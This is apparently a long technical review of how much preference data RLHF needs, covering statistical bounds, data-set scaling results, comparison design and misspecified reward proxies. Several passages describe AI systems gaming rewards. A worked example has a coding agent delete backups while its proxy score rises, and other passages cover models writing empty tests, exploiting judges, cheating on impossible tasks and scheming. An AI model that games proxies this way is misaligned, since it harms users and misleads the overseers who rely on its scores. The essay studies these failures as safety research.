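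### Two more favourable bounds

That penalty can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the penalty is part of the objective, the number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Roughly speaking, the objective is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the scores lowers it only in proportion to the square of the error. If the squared error is about $d/n$, keeping the loss to $\varepsilon$ takes about $d/\varepsilon$ comparisons, which is 10,000 for a thousand features at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

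But their bound for comparisons collected during training has a factor of $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta = 1/\beta$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With scores between 0 and 1, the factor is 2.7 for $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\eta = 10$. A small $\eta$ reduces the number of comparisons needed largely because it limits how much the model can change. At $\eta = 1$, even the ideal model under this objective changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 2.7. If the starting model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the ideal model still gives it at least 0.37% of the time. For comparisons collected beforehand, the result also requires that the data cover the best model's answers.

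Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, go further and remove the dimension from the rate. They first show that if the training prompts make the features vary in every direction, on the order of $d$ prompts are enough to identify the true weights exactly. They then drop that condition and still prove that the loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

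Instead of full coverage, Li and colleagues assume that, for every prompt and answer, including the rarest, the part of the feature vector outside the directions found in the training data shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. In the example where candour never varies, that part stays at one full unit, so the assumption fails where a guarantee would be most useful. The theorem's constant also grows when some direction varies only slightly. The theory further assumes that the true reward of each answer is available, whereas comparisons give only noisy information about differences in reward. Li and colleagues checked the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions. Because their result assumes that more prompts bring coverage with them, it is best read as describing what good coverage would achieve.

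### Choosing the questions

An optician can find the right lens among millions of prescriptions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions, because each question depends on the previous answers. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses this example and works out how many comparisons this approach needs to rank $n$ items. The paper assumes that the items have known positions in a $d$-dimensional space and that the person ranks them by distance from some unknown ideal point, closest first. It also assumes that the person's answers are always consistent with that ranking.

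Each answer then shows which side of the boundary halfway between the two items the ideal point lies on. These boundaries divide the space into regions, one for each possible ranking. For $n$ items in $d$ dimensions there are about $n^{2d}/(2^d d!)$ regions, far fewer than the $n!$ orders that would otherwise be possible. For 100 items in two dimensions that is about 12 million, so in principle 24 yes-or-no answers could single out one ranking. Singling out an arbitrary order of 100 items takes about 525.

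Their algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers don't already imply the result. Once it has ranked $k$ items, the ideal point lies in a small region, and the chance that a given question about the next item is still open is of order $d/k^2$. There are $k$ such questions, so each new item costs about $d/k$ of them on average. Adding this up gives

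$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{d}{k} \;\approx\; d \log n.$$

In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of comparisons. With randomly chosen pairs in ten dimensions, even a 50% chance of finding the exact ranking requires comparing at least 93% of all 4,950 pairs, because a random selection is likely to miss one of the few pairs needed to complete the ranking.

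Noise takes away much of this advantage. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, and many people can answer the same question and settle it by majority vote, the number of comparisons rises to order $d\,(1-2p)^{-2}\log^2 n$. The factor $(1-2p)^{-2}$ is 1.6 when 10% of answers are wrong and 100 when 45% are. If one person repeats the same mistake each time, it is in general impossible to recover the exact ranking, but not an approximate one. Jamieson and Nowak tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With the sounds placed in three dimensions, the algorithm used answers for about 18.5% of the pairs and disagreed with the human judgements on 29% of all pairs. The three-dimensional map, built from all the judgements, disagreed with them on 21%.

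Under the Bradley-Terry model, the questions that such an algorithm selects are also the noisiest, because the preference between two answers with nearly equal scores is close to random. No choice of questions can then beat the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. If feature differences are at most one unit long, each comparison adds at most a quarter to the total information, and the average variance of the estimated weights is at least $4d/n$. Choosing questions well can still improve coverage, which made a hundredfold difference in the candour example.

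Statisticians call this experimental design. A popular version, D-optimal design, chooses the share $\pi(x)$ of comparisons to spend on each available feature difference $x$ so as to maximise

$$\log\det \sum_x \pi(x)\, x x^{\top}.$$

With only the helpfulness pairs and the candour pairs available, the determinant is $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the D-optimal design gives half the comparisons to each. Under a D-optimal design, $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ is at most $d$ for every available difference, by a 1960 theorem of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz that *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In the example, $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ falls from 100 to 2 for candour, so the same accuracy takes a fiftieth of the comparisons.

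The standard error for any one pair is then at most $\sqrt{4d/n}$, so the $d/\varepsilon^2$ rate holds for every available pair, and not only on average. But this is true only of a pair picked in advance. Training searches through a huge number of answers for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. A guarantee that covers whatever answers it finds has to multiply the two factors in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound, and with a coverage term of $\sqrt d$ the requirement becomes

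$$n \approx \frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a thousand features at an error of 0.1, that is 100 million comparisons instead of 100,000. The number for a given model could lie anywhere between these, depending on how strongly training exploits errors in the scores and how many directions the model's answers can vary in.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) says that most designs so far are meant to make the reward model accurate. The paper instead chooses a fixed set of comparisons by a criterion tied to how well the trained model will perform. This change is sensible, because there is no reason to use half the comparisons on candour if the trained model's answers will hardly differ in it. But any design can only choose among the pairs in its pool and balance the features that someone has included.

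Choosing which comparisons to request also becomes computationally harder as the dimension rises. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used comparisons to search for the lowest point of a long curved valley, a standard test function. They compared a neural reward model that estimates its own uncertainty with an older method based on Gaussian processes. In two dimensions, the neural method's final error was 44% lower. In ten, the older method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural method used all 4,000. In fifty, only the neural method could run, and it was still improving when it reached its ten-hour limit. They kept the calculation manageable by estimating uncertainty only in the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their language-model version. This treats the features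 below that layer as known, so the method can't detect a missing feature.

### Twenty billion demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong post, gives a much higher number. It estimates that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion expert demonstrations, and that ten dimensions would take roughly 200 times fewer. The post's author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

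The formula comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a program that watches an expert, for instance a driver, and tries to do as well by the expert's own unknown standards. The reward in each situation is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, and rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It suffices to watch

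$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's total reward with probability $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives 21 billion for $k = 1{,}000$ and 120 million for $k = 10$, a ratio of 177. These settings reproduce the post's figures.

The theorem shows that 21 billion demonstrations are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail, so the post is wrong to treat this number as a minimum. The allowed error is also very small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total reward can be as high as 100, so an error of 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum. Allowing an error of 10% of the maximum reduces the numbers to 2.1 million and 12,000.

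The factor of $k$ in front turns out to be unnecessary too. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for their algorithm, where $\varepsilon'$ is a third of $\varepsilon$ if there are no other sources of error. With the post's settings, that is 190 million for 1,000 features and 108 million for ten. Going from 1,000 features to ten then saves a factor of 1.8, not 200. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire concluded that the same analysis probably applies to the older algorithm as well.

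The program estimates how much of each feature the expert's behaviour produces on average. Abbeel and Ng require the whole list of $k$ averages to be accurate in Euclidean distance, which means getting each one right to within about $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$. Halving an error takes four times the data, so the $\sqrt k$ becomes a factor of $k$ in the data needed. But both papers assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single average. It is therefore enough to get each average right to within an amount that doesn't depend on $k$, which removes the factor of $k$. The logarithm remains because all $k$ estimates have to be right at once.

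Learning a thousand values can still be much harder than learning ten. Abbeel and Ng point out that their program may never recover the expert's reward function, because it only has to match the expert's average behaviour. It could drive as well as the expert even if its learned weights don't show which of the expert's habits mattered. Overseeing a model in situations that no expert has demonstrated requires learning the weights themselves, and the $d/\varepsilon^2$ rate and the coverage term are a better guide to how many comparisons that takes.

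The post also proposes a test, which is to train on more and more comparisons about values and measure how well the result predicts new ones. With $k$ dimensions, the improvement should slow somewhere between $k\log k$ and $k^2$ comparisons, and the author expects this elbow near 150 for about ten dimensions. The linear theory supports the general idea but predicts a gradual curve instead of a sharp elbow. For $k$ known features and $n$ comparisons, the avoidable error on the logarithmic scale used in training is about $k/(2n)$, which is 0.033 for ten features and 150 comparisons. A thousand features would need 15,000 comparisons to do as well. An early elbow wouldn't prove that values have only ten dimensions, because the curve would look almost the same if ten common concerns decided nearly every choice and hundreds of others each decided one in ten thousand.

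### When cheap judgements can replace expensive ones

Developers can often get many judgements from people with little expertise and only a few from real experts. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, ask when the cheap ones reduce the number of expert judgements needed. Their example is a crowd of student doctors and one experienced doctor. They prove that the students' judgements help under four conditions:

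1. The students and the expert group cases in the same way. Two patients get the same advice from the students exactly when they get the same advice from the expert.
2. Everything the expert might advise is something the students also advise to somebody, even if they give it to the wrong patients.
3. A small number $D$ of coordinates is enough to describe all this advice.
4. Cases that the students treat almost alike are also cases that the expert treats almost alike.

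We can then learn from the students how to sort cases into groups and how to phrase each kind of advice. The expert's judgements are needed only to learn the step in between, a function of $D$ coordinates that matches each group with the right advice. Without the students, we would have to learn a function of the $D'$ coordinates of a general-purpose representation, where $D'$ is much larger than $D$.

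The saving is exponential because the score can vary freely here, so replacing $D'$ with $D$ changes the exponent. But the number of expert judgements that the theorem guarantees to be enough still grows exponentially with $D$. It is about ten trillion for three dimensions at an error of 0.1, ignoring the overall constant and setting the various smoothness constants to 1. The theorem also assumes that the students' data have already revealed the grouping and the phrasing perfectly. The theorem is useful for showing what kind of cheap judgement helps, but much less useful for planning a budget.

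The first condition is the hard one to meet. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues expect student doctors to meet it, because they learn early which symptoms matter, but don't expect crowd workers without medical training to. Someone who gives the same advice for every headache produces data in which a dangerous headache and a harmless one look identical, and no later correction can separate them. The same applies if the cheap judge is another language model. If it can't distinguish a report that hides a failed test from an honest one, its judgements won't capture the difference, however many are collected, and the experts have to supply it.

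## How much preference data is used in practice, and what does more of it buy?

Developers have disclosed preference data sets of up to 40 million pairs, a hundred times the 400,000 comparisons that theory suggests for a thousand known features. The largest sets were assembled from existing data, not by paying people to compare answers. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and the one with more net user votes is treated as preferred. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public collections and kept 26 million. Experiments often use smaller sets. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label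 300,000 pairs.

| Data set | Year | Size | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 prompts | People |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | about 7,000 pairs | Trained annotators |
| WorldPM | 2025 | 15 million pairs | People, through votes on a website |
| SynPref-40M, for Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | Mostly models, guided by human labels |
| Aouad and colleagues | 2026 | 300,000 pairs | A reward model |

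In the Skywork project, people checked labels only in the first stage, which produced about a million pairs. Liu and colleagues put all the public pairs that already had human labels into that stage, so the remaining pairs depend on models' judgements.

### Which tests keep improving

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the StackExchange votes and measured their prediction error on twelve test sets as the training data grew. Three of the sets are adversarial, containing well-written answers with planted errors or answers that miss the question. On these, the error fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same percentage.

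Six sets are objective: their questions cover programming, mathematics or science and have answers that can be checked. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none. The other three sets are subjective and record the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. On these, the error soon levelled off or rose for models of every size.

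The steady improvement on adversarial tests doesn't fit the simplest low-dimensional picture, in which a reward model only has to set the weights of known features. With a thousand features, its avoidable error after 400,000 comparisons would be about 0.001 on the logarithmic scale, and any further gain would be too small to notice. A model that is still improving after millions of pairs must be learning new features, or learning from kinds of pairs that are rare in the data.

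Some evidence supports the second. StackExchange users usually prefer the longer of two answers. Where the longer answer had won, the models picked the winner in 82% of pairs almost from the start, and that figure hardly changed with more data. Where the shorter answer had won, they started at 57% and improved only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Another WorldPM experiment gives more support to the idea that comparisons in one domain can replace comparisons in another. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices as well as one trained on 800,000 pairs from all of StackExchange (62.9% and 62.8%). On RewardBench, a general test, the mathematics-trained model scored only about one point lower.

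### What a plateau can mean

A reward model may stop improving with more data because it has learned everything there is to learn, as one would expect if preferences had few dimensions. It may also stop because the labels are noisy. If the better answer won 70% of the time in every pair, a perfect model would be right 70% of the time, with an average log loss of 0.61, and more data would not improve either figure. The test may also reward something different from the training data, or fail to measure what the model is still learning.

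In WorldPM, the error on subjective tests rose at least partly because of the tests themselves. Few dimensions or noisy labels could stop the error from falling, but they wouldn't by themselves make it rise. Some of the tests favoured long, formatted answers, and Wang and colleagues found that their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on. After correcting for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective tests. More data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

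They also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers and had other language models judge the results. With the 72-billion-parameter model, results on AlpacaEval were best after 600,000 training pairs, while results on Arena Hard improved until about 10 million. The judge is instructed to value concise answers on Arena Hard, but only to pick the better output on AlpacaEval. Since the plateau moves by a factor of more than ten when the judge's instructions change, we can't infer the dimension of human preferences from it.

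Noise can't have set the limit on the Chatbot Arena test either, because the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 77.3% on it. The two studies appear to score the test almost identically, since an older reward model, ArmoRM, got 60.2% in one and 60.6% in the other. The StackExchange votes probably don't reflect something that Chatbot Arena users care about. Some of Liu and colleagues' public collections may also resemble the test more closely, which would help explain the gap.

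A test can also hide the benefit of more data if models already score near its maximum. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, the new Skywork model, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 96.7% and an older one scored 96.9%. On questions about following precise instructions, the same two models scored 66.2% and 37.5%.

More pairs can even go with worse results on safety. When Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion model from scratch as a reward model on three public data sets, they got these accuracies:

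| Training pairs | Choices of Chatbot Arena users | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 69.4% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 69.6% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 60.5% |

The three sets differ in content as well as size, so size alone may not explain the results. But having a hundred times as many comparisons didn't make up for whatever the largest set lacked.

Liu and colleagues' results show how much label quality matters. In an early version of their data with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas adding checked pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. When they reversed the labels on pairs they had discarded from the full set and added those pairs back, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many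 of the original labels had probably been the wrong way round.

### How slowly the benefit grows

Prediction error is only an intermediate measure, because developers want the trained model to give better answers. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on that improvement from a simple picture. Suppose that the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws then lies, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A data set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers. If a share $p$ of them are suitable for a new prompt, the average gain satisfies

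$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ limits how far the trained model may move from the starting model, on the same scale as the penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit.

In their experiments, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the 70-billion-parameter model's labels. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain, and it fitted better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. If the gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. Doubling the gain achieved with 300,000 comparisons would take about $10^{22}$ comparisons ($300{,}000^4$).

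The formula has no term for dimension because it treats the scores of different answers as independent. Growth is slow because exceptionally good answers are rare, and it would be slow whether preferences had ten dimensions or ten thousand. The formula also describes only the average score, which a disastrous answer in one case out of a million barely affects.

### Choosing and arranging the comparisons

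If extra comparisons of the same kind bring so little, it may pay to choose them better. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, tested this on five collections of safety comparisons with 259,000 pairs in total. They represented each pair by the difference between a language model's representations of the two answers. They then found the main directions of variation in the largest collection and added directions that appeared only in the others. Their algorithm picks one pair at a time, favouring pairs with large components in directions that the earlier picks cover poorly. It maximises a log-determinant, as D-optimal design does. These are the results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters after direct preference optimisation:

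| Training pairs | Attacks resisted | Truthfulness and toxicity tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 52.5% |
| 30,000 at random | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| 10,000 chosen for coverage | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| 30,000 chosen for coverage | 96.6% | 57.6% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 60.3% |

Training on 11.6% of the pairs produced about 95% of the improvement in resisting attacks that the full set produced. Coverage was only part of the reason, because a version of the algorithm that scored pairs in the same directions but ignored overlap between them reached 96.1% with 30,000 pairs, though only 90.8% with 10,000. The advantage over random choice was smaller in a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where one kind of attack succeeded 81.7% of the time before training, 6.5% after training on random pairs and 0.2% after training on chosen ones.

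The attacks came from separate benchmarks, so they tested the model on unfamiliar prompts and tricks. But the training pairs were also about safety, and Zhang and colleagues say they haven't tested the method systematically in other domains. All 259,000 pairs already had labels, so selecting among them saved computing time but not human labelling.

Carefully selecting which examples to label doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection under a fixed labelling budget, with pairs drawn from the model's own recent answers, and found random selection hard to beat. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found no benefit from asking an expert about the answers on which a cheaper judge was inconsistent or wrong. Selection probably helped Zhang and colleagues because they merged several existing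 collections, which contained many near-duplicates to avoid.

How comparisons connect to one another can matter even when their number stays the same. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of producing about 20,000 pairs per task, with GPT-4 judging the pairs. In the usual method, the model writes every answer independently. In the other, answers branch like a tree, so two may share their first half and differ only in how they continue.

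Qiu and colleagues use a network to explain the advantage of trees. Each answer is a node, each comparison links two nodes, and further links join answers that the model already treats as similar. To compare two answers that nobody has compared, a reward model has to combine the evidence along a path between them, and every link adds uncertainty. They prove that trees can reduce this uncertainty by a factor of order $\log n/\log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. That is about 4 for 20,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. This advantage holds when tasks are very varied and data is limited. Under other conditions, the two designs do equally well or trees do worse.

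Models trained with the tree data beat the others in 74% of contests in conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in summarising dialogues. GPT-4 also judged these contests. The prompts were new but came from the same three tasks, so the experiment shows better generalisation within a task but did not test whether it extends to a new one. With tree data, judges who skip the shared beginnings also read about a fifth less text on average.

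### When a little data changed a lot

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that a small set of carefully designed safety examples made open models much safer, but that too many made them overcautious. The safety of the answers also depended strongly on whether a prompt was phrased as an instruction, a question or an opinion, so even rewording a prompt can test generalisation.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested models much further from the training data. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with synthetic conversations designed to elicit fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains. The resulting model improved on 44 of 53 outside tests, the result Africa and Irving cite, compared with a model that had the same amount of training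 without these conversations. The average change was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Other people wrote many of the tests, using different formats and grading methods. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may still depend on some of the same traits, such as honesty, and they ran two stricter experiments. A model trained on new conversations that left out health and science still improved on tests about health. Another model, trained on new conversations only about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. Its score on impossible programming tasks, which test whether a model will cheat, rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

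This is the best evidence so far that training in one domain can stand in for training in another. The training moved many behaviours together, more than one would predict from how existing models differ. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.11, and the first principal component explained 28% of the variance, compared with 60% in Petrova and Burden's study.

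Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model had refused, the new model was still better on 19 of 20 tests. But on the test for scheming, the two were practically equal (0.551 and 0.549), so the gain there may come mostly from refusals. By another measure, the new model still misbehaved in 39.4% of the scheming tests, down from 68.0%. The paper gives the share of new data but not the number of conversations, so one can't convert the 5% into a number of judgements.

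### Written principles and labels from models

A language model wrote those conversations and the criteria for a good response to each one, and no person compared any answers. Training with these criteria, which were about traits, produced significant improvements on seven of ten tests. To find out whether the conversations or the criteria mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of the tests, so the useful information was in the criteria.

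A written principle can supply much more information than a comparison. By the earlier calculation, learning one weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons. A rule about being gentle with people in distress might set that weight correctly in fifty kinds of situation, and learning the weight separately for each would take 20,000 comparisons. This works only if the model applying the rule has already learned to interpret it as its writers do. In Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model's judgements then guide further training. Kundu and colleagues (2023) found that the single principle "do what's best for humanity" partly worked even against bad traits that nobody had listed.

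Models can sometimes supply the labels without any rules from people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares reward models trained on such labels with reward models trained on human ones. The model-made labels outperformed a set of 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. With about 5,000 pairs, human labels did better than model-made ones for Sonnet and slightly worse for Haiku. A few hundred human comparisons were evidently too few to draw out the models' existing abilities, but several thousand added something more for Sonnet, the stronger model.

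Ye and Benton measured how much of an expert's time written feedback can save. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment research, with a stronger Claude model standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores required on the order of 100,000 scores. For the stories, using a cheaper judge with a rubric based on the expert's comments achieved up to 35% of the improvement from direct training, with a fiftieth as many expert judgements. For the research plans, the cheaper judge did no better with rubrics than without them.

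Training the cheaper judge to reproduce the expert's full written reasoning worked much better, achieving the whole improvement with a third of the judgements for the stories and a tenth for the research plans. Judges trained only on the expert's scores were much easier for the model to exploit. With rubrics, the expert spent most of the effort choosing between versions of the judge and noticing when the model had begun to score higher without getting better.

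People still have to do that kind of checking, and doing it well takes time. When language models alone filtered Liu and colleagues' data, the reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points. It rose by 0.4 points when people did the filtering and saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each case and could search for facts, run code and consult other models.

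The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of dimensions. If a model's judgements are wrong 10% of the time, checking a random sample of 1,000 is enough to measure that rate to within about two percentage points, however many qualities the judgements depend on. But the sample measures only the overall rate, and a model that is always wrong about one rare kind of answer could still have a low error rate.

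## Can training move bad behaviour outside the dimensions that the data cover?

Gaps in developers' comparisons are a problem because training can change the qualities that the comparisons leave out. When two qualities compete for the same time or effort, rewarding one tends to reduce the other. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this does lasting damage.

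### An attribute that nobody mentioned

In their model, $L$ attributes describe everything a person cares about, and the person's utility rises with each of them. An agent acts for this person, but its objective, called the proxy, depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. Resources are limited, so the agent can't keep raising all the attributes at once.

Take a coding agent whose work has three attributes: features $f$, polish $p$ and caution $c$. Caution below zero means removing safeguards that were already there, for instance deleting backups to free storage. Suppose that resources limit $f + p + c$ to 6 and that the utility is

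$$U = 3 - 2^{-f} - 2^{-p} - 2^{-c},$$

so that each extra unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The developers reward only features and polish, through the proxy $2 - 2^{-f} - 2^{-p}$. If the agent starts out very cautious and raises the two rewarded attributes equally, this happens:

| Features | Polish | Caution | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
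| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 1.88 | −1.13 |
| 5 | 5 | −4 | 1.94 | −13.06 |

At first, utility rises with the proxy because the agent was more cautious than it needed to be. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising but utility falls sharply.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute such as caution were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to add features. That would raise the proxy, so the agent would not have settled yet.

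This isn't always harmful. If caution could not fall below 1, the agent would settle at 2.5, 2.5 and 1, with a utility of 2.15, which is higher than at the start. The second theorem gives conditions under which harm is certain. Suppose that, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least $u$ is closed and bounded. Then utility eventually falls to any given level, however low, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Requiring the sets to be closed and bounded roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

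Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can put only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, the users and designers end up worse off than at the start.

The theorem assumes that every attribute uses some resource, and that the agent can trade any attribute for any other and maximises the proxy. Language models may not meet these conditions. Admitting a mistake takes one sentence, so omitting the admission frees almost no resources, although it may raise the score directly if annotators dislike reading about mistakes. Training also stops at some point. A developer who stopped at the second row of the table would get the best possible result, but would have to choose when to stop without seeing the last column.

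The paper also analyses two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps all unmentioned attributes as they were, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, holding caution at 4 leaves two units for features and polish, which is what they already had, so nothing improves or gets worse. It is also hard to tell an agent to preserve a large number of attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it includes whatever currently brings the most utility per unit of resource. At the start, another unit of features or polish is worth about 0.35 and another unit of caution only 0.04, so the developers had chosen the right two for the proxy. By the second row all three are worth 0.17, and after that caution is worth the most. People who noticed this could stop the agent or change the proxy. The guarantee holds only if the agent wastes no resources,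 it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and those people know that caution exists. If no two answers in a set of comparisons differ in caution, the comparisons produce this kind of incomplete proxy, and the coverage term in the earlier bound is infinite.

### Small errors that training seeks out

A reward model can include everything that matters and be nearly right on average, yet still do harm. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, argues that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is the true reward that the trained model loses compared with the best possible model.

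A simplified version with a single prompt shows why. Let $D(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the data, $r$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. The average error on the data is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_y D(y)\,|\hat r(y) - r(y)|.$$

A trained model gives answer $y$ with some other probability $\pi(y)$, so its average error can be larger than $\varepsilon$ by a factor of up to $\max_y \pi(y)/D(y)$. This factor is at most $1/D_{\min}$, where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer. The mistake can enter twice, once by underrating the best model's answers and once by overrating the trained model's, and so

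$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{D_{\min}}.$$

A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but the error has to be low compared with the probability of the rarest answer. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. For a language model, the required error is too small to achieve in practice. Even if the model gave each token a probability of one half, a 100-token answer would have a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

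The bound describes the worst case, which optimisation tends to produce. Suppose that the reward model is perfect except that it scores one harmful answer, which makes up a millionth of the data, one point too high. Its average error is only a millionth of a point. But if the extra point gives the harmful answer the highest score, a model trained without any restraint will give that answer every time.

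The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits $\pi(y)/D(y)$, at least when the data come from that starting model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal trained model has

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose again that the harmful answer starts at one in a million and that the reward model scores it one point above all the others. At $\beta = 1$ its probability rises to 2.7 in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 2.2%, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it reaches 99.8%. As $\beta$ falls, the penalty stops working abruptly, at a value that depends on how rare the error is, which developers don't know. A thousand different harmful answers with the same starting probability and the same inflated score would together make up 96% of the output at $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty avoids this, but it equally holds back good answers that the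 starting model rarely gives.

Such errors can easily come from people's judgements. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. An annotator who prefers programs with many tests probably wants programs that work. In ordinary data, programs with many tests usually do work, so the reward model makes few mistakes by rewarding tests. A model trained hard against that reward model might write thousands of tests that check nothing.

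### Is there room for bad behaviour to hide?

In the Resolution agenda, Africa and Irving describe the pessimistic case against their own programme. If researchers find a thousand dimensions of behaviour and train a model to sit at the right point in all of them, the training may just push the bad behaviour into a thousand others, because a model with trillions of weights has many more dimensions.

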